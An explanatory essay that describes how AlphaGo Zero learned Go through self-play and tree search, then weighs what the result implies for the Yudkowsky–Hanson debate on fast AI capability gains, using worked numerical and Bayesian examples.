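# Whether fast gains in AI capability require general intelligence: the argument from Go

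## Go and the program that taught itself to play it

AlphaGo Zero is a computer program that plays Go, a board game more than 2,500 years old. DeepMind, an AI company that Google acquired in 2014, presented it in October 2017. The program began by placing stones at random. It had the rules of the game but no record of how people play, and it improved only by playing against itself. After three days, it won all 100 games against an earlier DeepMind program that had defeated Lee Sedol, then one of the best professionals. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues end their *Nature* paper on the program, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by noting that humankind built up its knowledge of Go from millions of games over thousands of years, while AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of it, and found some new strategies, in a few days.

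AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. It had no general intelligence, which is the ability to become competent at a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, without anyone rebuilding the system for each. If such a narrow program could overtake centuries of human study in three days, AI systems might make very fast gains in other fields too, before anyone builds a general one. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Eliezer Yudkowsky took the result as evidence for that view and against the position of the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he had long argued about how fast AI would advance. How strongly the result supports either side depends a good deal on what the program did.

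### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid, which has 361 intersections. Stones do not move after they are placed. A player captures an opposing stone, or a connected group of them, by filling every empty intersection next to it, and then removes it from the board. The ko rule forbids a move that would restore the previous position, so that players cannot capture and recapture forever. The game ends when both players pass. Players score points for the parts of the board they have secured, White receives a few extra points (the komi) for moving second, and the player with more points wins.

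Go comes from China, where the earliest written reference to it dates from about 548 BCE, and it reached Korea and Japan between the fifth and seventh centuries CE. A beginner can learn the rules in minutes, but strong players spend years studying strategy. They inherit much of what they study, including proverbs, collections of problems about whether a group of stones can survive, and joseki, which are standard sequences of corner moves that earlier players found fair to both sides. Yudkowsky adds that experts teach children from an early age. A young professional therefore starts from what previous generations learned and may add a little to it.

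Go is hard for computers because of its size. A program could in principle play perfectly by following every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, and programs have solved tic-tac-toe and checkers exactly. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, estimates in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) that a game of Go lasts around 150 moves, with around 250 choices at each. That makes a tree of roughly 10^360 positions, compared with an estimated 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

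### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind designed its program to search a very small, well-chosen part of the tree. Tree search means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. Go programs had used a form of it, Monte Carlo tree search, since the 2000s. This method looks further into moves that have done well so far, but also looks briefly at moves it has hardly tried. The first AlphaGo added two neural networks to guide the search. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters repeatedly, a little at a time, to bring the function's outputs closer to a set of targets.

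AlphaGo's search used two networks. The policy network took in a board position and gave a probability for each possible move, which let the search ignore most moves. The value network estimated who would win from a position, so the search could judge it without playing the game out.

In Dean's account, DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million moves from an online Go server. Without any search, the resulting network won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program. DeepMind then used reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a score given to outcomes. The network played against an earlier version of itself, which researchers call self-play, and the score was a win or a loss. After each game, an update made the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's moves less likely.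 After more than a million of these games, the network won 85% of its games against Pachi. It then played another 30 million games against itself to provide the examples from which the value network learned to predict results.

In October 2015 this program beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by 5 games to 0. It was the first time a computer had defeated a professional on the full-sized board, and Silver (2016), in the first paper on AlphaGo, recalled that people had thought this was at least a decade away. A stronger version played Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016 and won by 4 games to 1. In the second game it played move 37, which commentators almost unanimously said no human would choose. The network trained on human games estimated the chance of a strong player making that move at about 1 in 10,000. So although AlphaGo had started from human examples, it had already departed from them.

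The next version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017, and in May it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. Master had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games, and its inputs included features of the position that engineers had chosen by hand. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced that October, used neither. It also combined the policy and value networks into one and dropped rollouts, the quick simulated games that earlier programs used to help evaluate a position.

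### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero's training is a cycle in which a network guides a search, the search produces better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and the network then learns to imitate the search. Silver and colleagues write the network as

(**p**, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position, together with the seven positions before it and the colour of the player to move, and θ is the network's parameters. The output **p** is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. v is a single number that predicts the winner. The paper describes v as the probability that the player to move will win, but it runs from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), with 0 for an even game. Training starts from random parameters, so the first values of **p** and v are useless.

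Before every move the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a path down the tree of possible continuations. At each position along the path it picks the move a with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) = c_puct × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average of the network's evaluations of all the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a, so it measures how well the move has turned out so far. U is a bonus for exploring. P(s, a) is the probability that the network gave the move before any search, and N(s, a) is the number of times that simulations have already taken it. The sum under the root is the total number of visits to all the moves b that are possible in the position. The constant c_puct sets how much the search explores. A move with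 a high P and few visits gets a large bonus. The bonus shrinks as the move gets more visits, and the choice comes to depend on Q.

When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The search stores the new move probabilities there and adds v to the average Q of every move that led to the position. The next simulation starts with slightly better information.

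After the last simulation the search converts its visit counts into a fresh set of move probabilities, **π**:

π(a) = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s, b)^(1/τ)

The temperature, τ, controls how much chance affects the choice of move. During the first 30 moves of a training game τ is 1, so the program picks each move with probability proportional to its visits, which makes the games varied. Later τ is close to 0, and the program plays the most visited move. To add more variety, the program mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that it occasionally tries even moves that look unlikely.

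The program plays both sides in this way until the game is over and the rules settle who won. It then goes back over the game and stores three things for each position: the position s, the search probabilities **π**, and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. These records are the whole of the training material. The network learns from them by reducing a loss, a number that is large when its outputs are far from their targets:

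l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result and the predicted one. The second term is the cross-entropy. It multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds up the products and reverses the sign. For a given **π** it is smallest when **p** equals **π**. The third term adds up the squares of all the parameters and multiplies the sum by a small constant c (0.0001 in the paper), which makes the network less likely to fit chance features of particular games. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, changes each parameter a little in the direction that lowers l.

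After every 1,000 such updates, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it replaces that network and generates the next 25,000 games of self-play.

The loop can improve the network because search makes a player stronger. Even a mediocre network finds better moves by looking ahead than it would propose without search. Once it has learned to propose those moves directly, the same amount of search can find still better ones. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), DeepMind's account for general readers, describes the gain from each round as small. But the gains add up, and because the network plays against itself, its opponent improves at exactly the same pace. A network trained only to imitate its own searches could grow steadily more confident in a mistake. Training on the game result, z, helps prevent this because z is determined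 by the rules of Go, independently of the network's evaluation.

The paper measures how much search contributes. The final version of AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time. The same network without search, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055, a little below that of the program that beat Fan Hui.

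### One position through the loop

A small example with invented numbers, including a c_puct of 1, shows how the parts work together. Black is to move early in a game and has only three moves worth considering, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and it gives the position a value v of 0.1, slightly in Black's favour. The network favours A, but B is the best move. Suppose the positions the search reaches through A have an average value of 0.05, those through B 0.25, and those through C −0.2. After 16 simulations, the tally is as follows.

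| Move | Network's probability P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.30 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The visits total 16, whose square root is 4, so the bonus for A is 0.6 × 4 / 7, or 0.34. The next simulation goes to A despite B's better results so far, because the network gave A a high probability and A has had too few visits to be ruled out. That visit lowers A's bonus, and the following simulation goes to B. As the search continues, the bonuses shrink and B's higher average leads the search to choose it more often. By the end of 1,600 simulations, B has about 1,480 visits, A about 110 and C fewer than ten. With τ at 1, the search probabilities **π** are roughly 0.07 for A, 0.92 for B and 0.01 for C, although the network had originally given A twice the probability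 of B.

The program most likely plays B. Suppose that Black goes on to win, so that z is 1. The record of this position now corrects both the network's move probabilities and its predicted result. The squared error for the result is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81, and the cross-entropy for the moves, with natural logarithms, is 1.17. Leaving aside the small third term, the loss is 1.98. If training moved the network's probabilities to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and its value to 0.2, the loss would fall to about 1.55. A real update changes the network far less. It averages over 2,048 positions, which the program draws at random from the latest 500,000 games, because a single result is poor evidence about a single position. Black may have stood worse here and won through a blunder by White a hundred moves later, but such accidents largely cancel out over many games.

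When a later version of the network evaluates a similar position, it gives B more weight from the start. The search therefore needs fewer simulations to identify B as a good move, which leaves more for exploring the moves that follow.

### Three days and forty days

Over the first full training run, which lasted about three days, the program played 4.9 million games against itself, about 19 a second, and the network went through 700,000 updates. Silver and colleagues published games from several stages of the run. After 3 hours the program greedily tried to capture stones, much as a human beginner does. After 19 hours it showed a grasp of which groups live and which die, and of the difference between holding territory and having influence over open areas. In a game from hour 70, several battles take place at once and White wins by half a point.

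During training, AlphaGo Zero discovered joseki that professionals use, and later it chose previously unknown variations over them. It learned in a different order from human players, though. Beginners learn almost at once about ladders, which are long chains of forced captures that can run across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was by DeepMind's ratings stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul, which had trained for several months. At 72 hours the team held a formal match between the two, with the same limit of two hours per player as in Seoul, and AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games.

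Beating AlphaGo Master took longer. DeepMind trained a second AlphaGo Zero from scratch, with a network about twice as deep, for approximately 40 days and 29 million games, and it beat Master by 89 games to 11. The paper reports no match between Master and the three-day program, so the claim that three days were enough is based on the 100–0 result.

All these matches were between programs, so the evidence that AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players in three days is indirect. It rests on a 100–0 win over a program that had beaten Lee in four games out of five. The evidence is still strong, because that score leaves little doubt about which program was better, and a player who won one game in five against the weaker program would probably have done badly against the stronger one.

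In December 2017 the same group reported that the method worked beyond Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which kept AlphaGo Zero's loss function and search. Among other changes, it allowed for draws and updated one network continually, whereas AlphaGo Zero had adopted a new network only if it beat the current best one. By the team's ratings, AlphaZero passed Stockfish, a champion chess program, after 4 hours of training, and Elmo, a champion program for shogi (Japanese chess), in under 2. In matches of 100 games it lost none to Stockfish and eight to Elmo, and it beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40. MuZero, published in 2020, learned without being given the rules.

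AlphaZero, however, used a separate network for each of its three games. The team trained each network from random parameters, and nothing that one learned passed to another. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

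## The argument from Go, premise by premise

Yudkowsky's argument depends on AlphaGo Zero being this narrow. The argument is part of a debate about general AI that he and Hanson began nine years earlier.

### The 2008 debate

Hanson works at George Mason University and Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In late 2008 they argued, in a long series of blog posts, about whether an AI could improve so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts and a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011.

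Yudkowsky expected the rise to take weeks or hours and to happen in one place, leaving one system far more intelligent than anything else. Much of his case concerned self-improvement, an AI's ability to improve its own design. But he also held that an AI's algorithm, which both men usually called its "architecture", mattered far more than its content, the facts, skills and special-purpose parts it uses. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the two men's predictions, quotes his 2011 estimate that about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two important ones, would take AI from below human level to above it. A small group that found them could get ahead of everyone else.

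Hanson doubted that a few insights would be enough. In the post that opens Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, he imagined a company called UberTool that builds a set of tools, uses them to build better ones, and keeps the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. He thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had already tried something similar. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a set of tools that would improve one another, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart understood what computers would be good for earlier than almost anyone, and his team used its own inventions, but it never became radically more productive. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually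 come from a large community of people who build and use them. He expected AI to develop in the same way, with many firms contributing parts and knowledge and the whole economy improving together.

The Cyc project was an extreme case of building up content. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had concluded that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little, so his team entered facts about the world into a database by hand. Hanson found this reasonable, but Yudkowsky thought the database contained almost no real knowledge of the world. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* clearly sides with Yudkowsky on this point, because later systems had no use for Cyc. It sides with Hanson on another. He had expected the many competing AI designs to converge on a standard one, which would make improvements easy to share, and most leading systems came to use the same kind of neural network.

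Cyc's failure did not settle whether content matters, because typing in facts is only one way to supply it. In 2011 Hanson imagined giving some people a better brain design and leaving them in a forest, cut off from everyone else. He argued that the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has inherited so much more knowledge. Yudkowsky countered with the gap between humans and other animals such as chimpanzees, which he attributed mainly to a better algorithm.

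### The premises and two conclusions

In 2016, after the first AlphaGo's success, Yudkowsky wrote that progress in Go had confirmed his side of the debate. His case became stronger the next year because AlphaGo Zero had learned without human games. He did not set out his argument in steps, but it has four premises.

1. People needed centuries to build up their knowledge of Go.
2. AlphaGo Zero used none of that knowledge, and after three days of training it played better than people do.
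3. AlphaGo Zero does not have general intelligence.
4. Its method is simple: one neural network, a search and self-play, with no features that engineers chose by hand and no special parts from other companies.

The weak conclusion is that AI capability can rise very fast in one domain without general intelligence. The strong conclusion is that we should also expect general AI, once someone builds it, to gain capability fast and in many domains.

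The weak conclusion follows from the first three premises. It is a claim about what can happen, so one clear case is enough, and it would hold even if the program were complicated. Yudkowsky cited both the three days of training and the two years in which Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind hardly bothered with human opponents. No AI had redesigned itself in that time, so he concluded that something resembling foom could happen even without self-improvement. Hanson did not dispute the weak conclusion and agreed that AI had often made impressive and rapid progress in narrow domains.

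The premise about simplicity matters for the strong conclusion because it concerns what the fast gain depended on. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to expect that adapting AI to any domain would take many components from many companies, and that no single laboratory would get far ahead. DeepMind had needed few such components. Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, it was because Google had special chips that others could not get, or DeepMind was unusually good at using existing ideas, or both. DeepMind's use of existing ideas partly supports Hanson, since some of them came from the wider research community that he had stressed.

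### The step from Go to general AI

Yudkowsky argues for the strong conclusion by first supposing that Hanson is right. Even an AI with general intelligence would then have to gain capability slowly, one domain at a time, with parts from a large market. General intelligence ought to help with learning, so an AI without it should gain no faster. But AlphaGo Zero lacked general intelligence and still learned fast, from a simple design and without human knowledge. If Hanson were right, Yudkowsky writes, the situation "should not look like this". So Hanson is probably wrong, and we should expect general AI to gain capability fast.

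This reasoning works only if the lack of general intelligence was a handicap for AlphaGo Zero, but in one respect narrowness made the job easier. Suppose one team has to build a program that plays Go, and another has to build one that also manages a warehouse, drafts contracts and learns whatever its owner needs next. The Go team can choose a network, a training loop and a measure of success to suit a single game. If the slow part of building general AI is making one system handle many kinds of task, the Go team skips that part, and its speed is little evidence of how long that part takes.

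Yudkowsky's step is much stronger if one general method can learn most tasks. Progress in Go would then show what that method can do on other tasks, and general intelligence would add to its speed. The four premises about Go do not establish whether one method can learn most tasks.

### The three-part assumption

Yudkowsky expected opponents to object that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing against itself. His answer was that people had the same closed system and still needed centuries. An opponent who expects slow progress because the wider world is different must, he argued, now assume three things:

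- The world holds many facts that are very hard to learn, even for an AI that gets through centuries of human-style learning in three days.
- People have learned these facts over centuries through cultural accumulation, in which each generation learns from the last and adds to it.
- AI cannot absorb the facts quickly from people, even though people learn them from one another.

Each part rules out a way for AI to catch up quickly. If the facts were easy to learn, an AI could discover them for itself. If people had not already gathered them, they would have no head start. And if AI could take them from people quickly, it would not have to rediscover them. An opponent who relies on this barrier therefore needs all three parts to be true, which is less likely than any one of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives the first part a probability of 80%, the second 80% if the first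 is true, and the third 60% if both are. The probability that all three are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 38%. Yudkowsky called the assumption "world-wrecking", because he thought the world would end if it was false, and he asked people to write it down and watch for evidence against it.

One reader who replied to Yudkowsky on the online forum LessWrong defended part of it, arguing that most of what people know comes from other people. Someone who has never been to China, for example, can learn facts about it only from what others have said or written. The reader argued that a general AI would be in the same position, whereas everything a Go player needs is in the board and the moves. This is a good reason to think human knowledge will matter to a general AI, but it does not show that an AI would be slow to absorb that knowledge.

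The assumption also leaves out some ways in which progress could be slow. An AI that quickly absorbed everything people know would then have to discover new facts, and if those were hard to learn, its progress could slow again. The assumption is also only about facts, so someone could reject all three parts and still expect general AI to develop slowly, because a broad system might need many abilities that people have to build and fit together. Hanson made this kind of objection.

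### Hanson's tools argument

Hanson had answered the 2016 version of the claim in *How Different AGI Software*, where he compared firms with nations. A small team working in secret can sometimes make one of its firm's products much better with a single innovation. A nation contains so many firms that one innovation barely changes its total output, so nations grow more steadily than firms. A Go program has roughly the scope of one product. General AI, by Hanson's definition, would come near human competence at almost every mental task that matters to an economy, so its scope is closer to a nation's. He argued that a sudden gain in Go fit the usual pattern for software and gave no reason to expect a sudden gain across all those tasks.

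He thought of the brain in much the same way. In *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016*, the notes of an interview with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he describes the brain as having many modules with different structures, several of which may work on a single task. The more modules a system has, the less an improvement to one of them is likely to help the whole. For example, if a task spends equal time in each of 20 modules, making one module ten times faster cuts the total time by only 4.5%.

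In his reply to the 2017 post, Hanson regarded AlphaGo Zero as a new software tool of a familiar kind. Programmers have long had simple, general methods that do one kind of job far better than any person. A short sorting program can put a million names in order almost at once. Linear regression finds the straight-line relationship that best fits a set of measurements and uses it to predict new ones. It relies on a still simpler tool, matrix inversion, which is a standard operation on tables of numbers. These methods are useful in many fields, yet all such tools together had not come close to producing general AI. Hanson praised AlphaGo Zero's developers and expected others to find more such tools, but he doubted that this was the last one anyone would need, or even close to the last.

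He accepted that architecture can matter a lot within a simple tool. But people solve most problems with complex combinations of tools, and managing the complexity is usually harder than finding the right few tools. For instance, an airline's booking system sorts lists all the time, but a better way of sorting would hardly improve the system. If general AI is also a complex combination of tools, finding the last missing one does not put a team far ahead.

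Hanson also said the debate was about one system against the whole world. He agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but doubted that one small system could outgrow the combined abilities of everyone else, including their AI, across a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy. AlphaGo Zero had overtaken people and other programs at only one game. Hanson's argument is a good reply to Yudkowsky's prediction of a local foom, but a weaker reply to the strong conclusion as stated above, because general AI could improve fast in many domains while many firms shared the gains.

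Hanson told AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, that people in the 1960s thought a machine that could solve chess could do anything (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*, 2019). He thinks they had not appreciated the range of tasks and environments that a general system must deal with. He accepts that AlphaGo was a "lump", or sudden advance, but considers it no larger than other lumps in the previous seventy years of computing.

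One important objection to the tools argument is that even if a general AI has to be complex, people may not have to build the complexity themselves. Open Philanthropy thought a few insights were more likely to let an AI learn very quickly how to do better in many areas than to improve it in all of them directly. A small set of learning algorithms could then produce a very complicated system. AlphaGo Zero is a small-scale example. Its training loop is short, but its knowledge of Go is spread over a huge number of parameters that no programmer set by hand. Hanson accepted that neither his view nor the opposite one was easy to disprove.

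### One more tool

Commenters on Hanson's reply argued with him about how much one more tool should count. One thought that AlphaGo Zero was weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, and that Hanson was treating it as almost no evidence. Hanson answered that he was treating it as the difference between having N simple general tools and having N + 1.

The reader objected that tools are not all alike. Earlier game programs had used complicated combinations of parts to capture a game's structure, whereas AlphaGo Zero needed very little information about Go and performed better without the complex details. The reader also thought that this tool gave a bigger advantage over a wider range of tasks than earlier tools had. Hanson disagreed, and the evidence of 2017 supported him on the range of tasks. People used sorting and regression in nearly every field, while AlphaZero, two months later, extended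 DeepMind's method only to chess and shogi.

The reader's point about removing details is harder to answer, because it goes against Hanson's claim that strong systems get their strength from detail. The strength of the point depends largely on whether the removal was part of a trend. Another commenter, who found Hanson more convincing overall, described two possibilities. Simple systems might keep replacing complicated ones, with each new design learning for itself what engineers used to adjust by hand. Or neural networks had only recently become practical and researchers were trying the simplest uses first, in which case later progress would require more parts and more special cases, as in ordinary software. AlphaGo Zero's success was compatible with both. A third reader counted AlphaGo Zero as a third or fourth data point, because neural networks had already done well at recognising images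 and playing Atari video games.

Hanson also compared the discovery of big tools to terrorist attacks. If a big attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent or more harmful, then every day without one is slight evidence of the opposite, and big attacks will happen now and then even if the underlying rate never changes. Similarly, the discovery of one more big tool might slightly favour Yudkowsky on the day it happens, but the record as a whole favours neither side.

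### When the Go result is strong evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes it clearer what the two men disagree about. Let F be the hypothesis that general AI will gain capability fast in many domains, S the hypothesis that it will gain slowly, and E the Go result. Then

P(F | E) / P(S | E) = P(F) / P(S) × P(E | F) / P(E | S)

P(E | F) means the probability of the Go result if F is true. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. If the result was equally likely under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the result should not change anyone's confidence in F.

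All the probabilities in this example are invented. Someone starts by giving F a probability of 30% and S a probability of 70%.

| View of the Go result | P(E given F) | P(E given S) | Likelihood ratio | New probability of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools can improve fast whether F or S is true | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 34% |
| If S were true, progress in Go would probably be slow too | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 72% |
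| As in the row above, but E is surprising even if F is true | 0.12 | 0.02 | 6 | 72% |

The first row is close to Hanson's view, and the second to Yudkowsky's. The third row is there because Yudkowsky admitted that he had not expected AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress. That does not weaken his argument, because a result that is unlikely under both hypotheses can still be strong evidence if it is much less likely under one of them.

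However, S could mean either that every domain, including Go, takes accumulated knowledge and many special parts, or that AI can master single domains fast but is slow to cover many. Suppose the 70% for S consists of 20% for slow progress in every domain and 50% for slow progress only in breadth. Suppose the probability of the Go result is 0.05 if every domain is slow, 0.5 if only breadth is slow, and 0.6 if F is true. After the result, the probability that every domain is slow falls from 20% to 2%, the probability that only breadth is slow rises from 50% to 57%, and the probability of F rises from 30% to 41%. The result nearly rules out slow progress in every domain, but it is only weak evidence for F over slow progress in breadth alone.

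Hanson's writing before AlphaGo Zero mostly fits the view that AI gains breadth slowly. In 2016 he said that one innovation could transform a single product, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes his reply that his view had always allowed for narrow tools that improved quickly. Yudkowsky himself described the Hansonian thesis as a claim about rapid gains in several domains at once, which a Go program does not test. But Hanson had also written in 2008 that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and someone who applied that to Go programs would have had reason to find AlphaGo Zero's simplicity surprising. The result should therefore count as some evidence against his view, though probably much less than the second row of the table suggests.

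Hanson's point about uneventful days can also be put in numbers. Suppose the chance of a major new tool in any year is 0.30 if F is true and 0.25 if S is true. A year with a new tool multiplies the odds on F by 0.30/0.25, or 1.2, and a year without one multiplies them by 0.70/0.75, or about 0.93. Ten years with three new tools multiply the odds by about 1.07, and ten years with two multiply them by about 0.83. On these numbers, counting only AlphaGo Zero and leaving out the years without a new tool would make the evidence for F look stronger than it is. A tool that quickly brought one system up to expert level in many unrelated fields would be stronger evidence for F, because slow progress in breadth makes such a tool unlikely.

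### The premises still in dispute

Neither man disputes that people spent centuries on Go or that AlphaGo Zero lacked general intelligence. The comparison between centuries and three days is more open to question, because AlphaGo Zero played millions of games in those three days. Its short training time therefore doesn't show that it learned quickly from each game.

Whether AlphaGo Zero's method is simple depends on what it is compared with. One commenter on Hanson's reply pointed out that it is complicated compared with linear regression. The commenter added that if a sceptic always answers that general AI will need something more complex than whatever DeepMind has just built, the words "simple" and "complex" stop being useful. Another commenter suggested using the size of the compiled program as a rough measure, but this does not settle how to count what a program learns from its training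 data. AlphaGo Zero's data added little complexity because the program generated it from the rules of Go, whereas a program trained on human writing learns a great deal that is not in its code.

The step to general AI is in dispute because nobody could tell from Go whether breadth comes from one learning method or from many parts. In *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson asked for evidence that could sway him: a formal dataset of software projects, to show whether some kinds of AI program combine unusually broad scope with unusually large jumps. He also thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad, such as the human brain or future AI.

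The third part of the assumption, that AI cannot absorb human knowledge quickly, is also contested. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* treats GPT-4, a 2023 language model, as some evidence for Hanson, because its training drew on a large share of everything people have written. The same training is evidence against the idea that AI must learn slowly from people, but Hanson's view of content does not depend on that idea.

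## How much of the gain was due to the algorithm

Yudkowsky attributed the fast progress in Go to DeepMind's improved and simplified architecture, but content and computing power could also have contributed. An algorithm is the general method by which a system learns and decides. AlphaGo Zero's includes its training loop, search and network design. Content includes the human games and hand-chosen features in the first AlphaGo. Computing power is the amount of calculation the hardware can do, in training or while choosing a move. If most of the gain came from computing power, AlphaGo Zero mainly shows what a large hardware budget can achieve, and is weaker evidence that a few good ideas can put one laboratory far ahead.

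### Ratings and hardware

DeepMind measured its programs in Elo points, a scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A lead of 600 points gives an expected score of 0.97, and a lead of 1,200 gives 0.999. The scale works best for players who are fairly close. When one side almost never loses, researchers have to work out the gap from games against players in between, so very large leads are less certain.

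Silver and colleagues list the ratings below, and Silver and Hassabis list the hardware each program used to play. GPUs are graphics processors, which also suit neural networks, and TPUs are chips Google designed for neural networks.

| Program | Hardware in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
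| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 Elo points stronger than the program that beat Lee, and it played on a twelfth as many TPUs, so the gain cannot be due to more computing power during play. It might still be partly due to the computing power used in training. Yuandong Tian of Facebook AI Research estimated in *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF* that one GPU would have needed 15.5 years to generate the 4.9 million games of the three-day training run.

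AlphaGo Master was rated 1,119 points above the program that beat Lee, which accounts for most of the rise. Master already had AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning method. AlphaGo Zero, which didn't use the human games and hand-chosen features that Master used, was another 327 points stronger. Yudkowsky stressed that DeepMind had thrown away human knowledge and got a better program. The ratings support this, but they suggest that the new design and learning method mattered more than discarding human knowledge. This comparison is between finished programs, so differences in how long or how well DeepMind trained them could account for part of either gap.

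### The comparison experiments

DeepMind also ran more controlled experiments. In one, it trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of human experts. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-play program overtook it in playing strength within a day. Silver and colleagues concluded that learning without human examples takes only a few more hours and eventually produces a much stronger player.

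The network design was the same, so the difference must have come from the training. But the human games were a fixed collection, while self-play kept producing new and better games for as long as the hardware ran. The experiment therefore changed the amount of computing power as well as the source of the examples. It also doesn't show that human games are a bad place to start, since Master started from them and then improved by self-play.

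To test the design of the network, DeepMind trained four networks on the same set of games, which AlphaGo Zero had generated. Two had the older, convolutional design, in which each layer detects small local patterns by applying the same test at every point on the board. The other two were residual networks, which group their convolutional layers into blocks and add each block's input to its output (Cazenave, 2020, *Mobile Networks for Computer Go*). This makes very deep networks easier to train. The residual design raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo points.

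The residual networks were also much bigger. According to *Learning to Play*, the first AlphaGo's policy network had 13 layers, whereas the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero's network had 39 before it split into its two outputs. Igami (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, wrote that much of AlphaGo Zero's improvement seemed to come from this larger size. A larger network needs more calculation for every position, so some of the 600 points may be due to computing power. But the residual design also made such a deep network practical to train, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

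Within each design, one network had separate parts for choosing moves and predicting the winner, and the other combined them. Combining them made the predictions of moves slightly worse and the predictions of the winner better, and added about 600 more points. *Learning to Play* attributes part of this gain to regularisation. A network that must use the same internal features for two tasks is less likely to fit chance patterns in its training games. A combined network also gives both answers in one calculation, which leaves time for more search. In *Re: AlphaGo Zero*, a 2017 message to the Computer-go mailing list, one reader wrote that both 600-point gains were much larger than those members had reported from earlier experiments, and thought joint training was the likely reason. Later programs kept both changes, which Cazenave (2021), in *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go*, describes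 as standard.

All four networks learned from the same games, so these experiments show only how well each design learns from good examples. In a self-play run of its own, the older design would have had to learn from its own weaker games, and the difference might have been greater.

The largest figure comes from turning off search during play, which lowered AlphaGo Zero's rating by 2,130 points. This measures how much the finished program depended on looking ahead, but not what the network could have learned without search, because every move it learned to imitate came from a search. Participants in an online discussion, *Is AlphaZero any good without the tree search*, made this point, and one added that a developer can train the network more so that it needs less search during play.

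Search also uses computing power, since the program evaluates many positions for each move instead of one. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open reimplementation of AlphaZero by Tian's group, found that doubling the search still added about 200 Elo points to its final program. At that rate, ten doublings, from one evaluation per move to about a thousand, would add 2,000 points. The rate is unlikely to be constant, but this estimate shows that the gain from search depends on both a good procedure and enough hardware to run it many times.

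### Why the gains do not divide into shares

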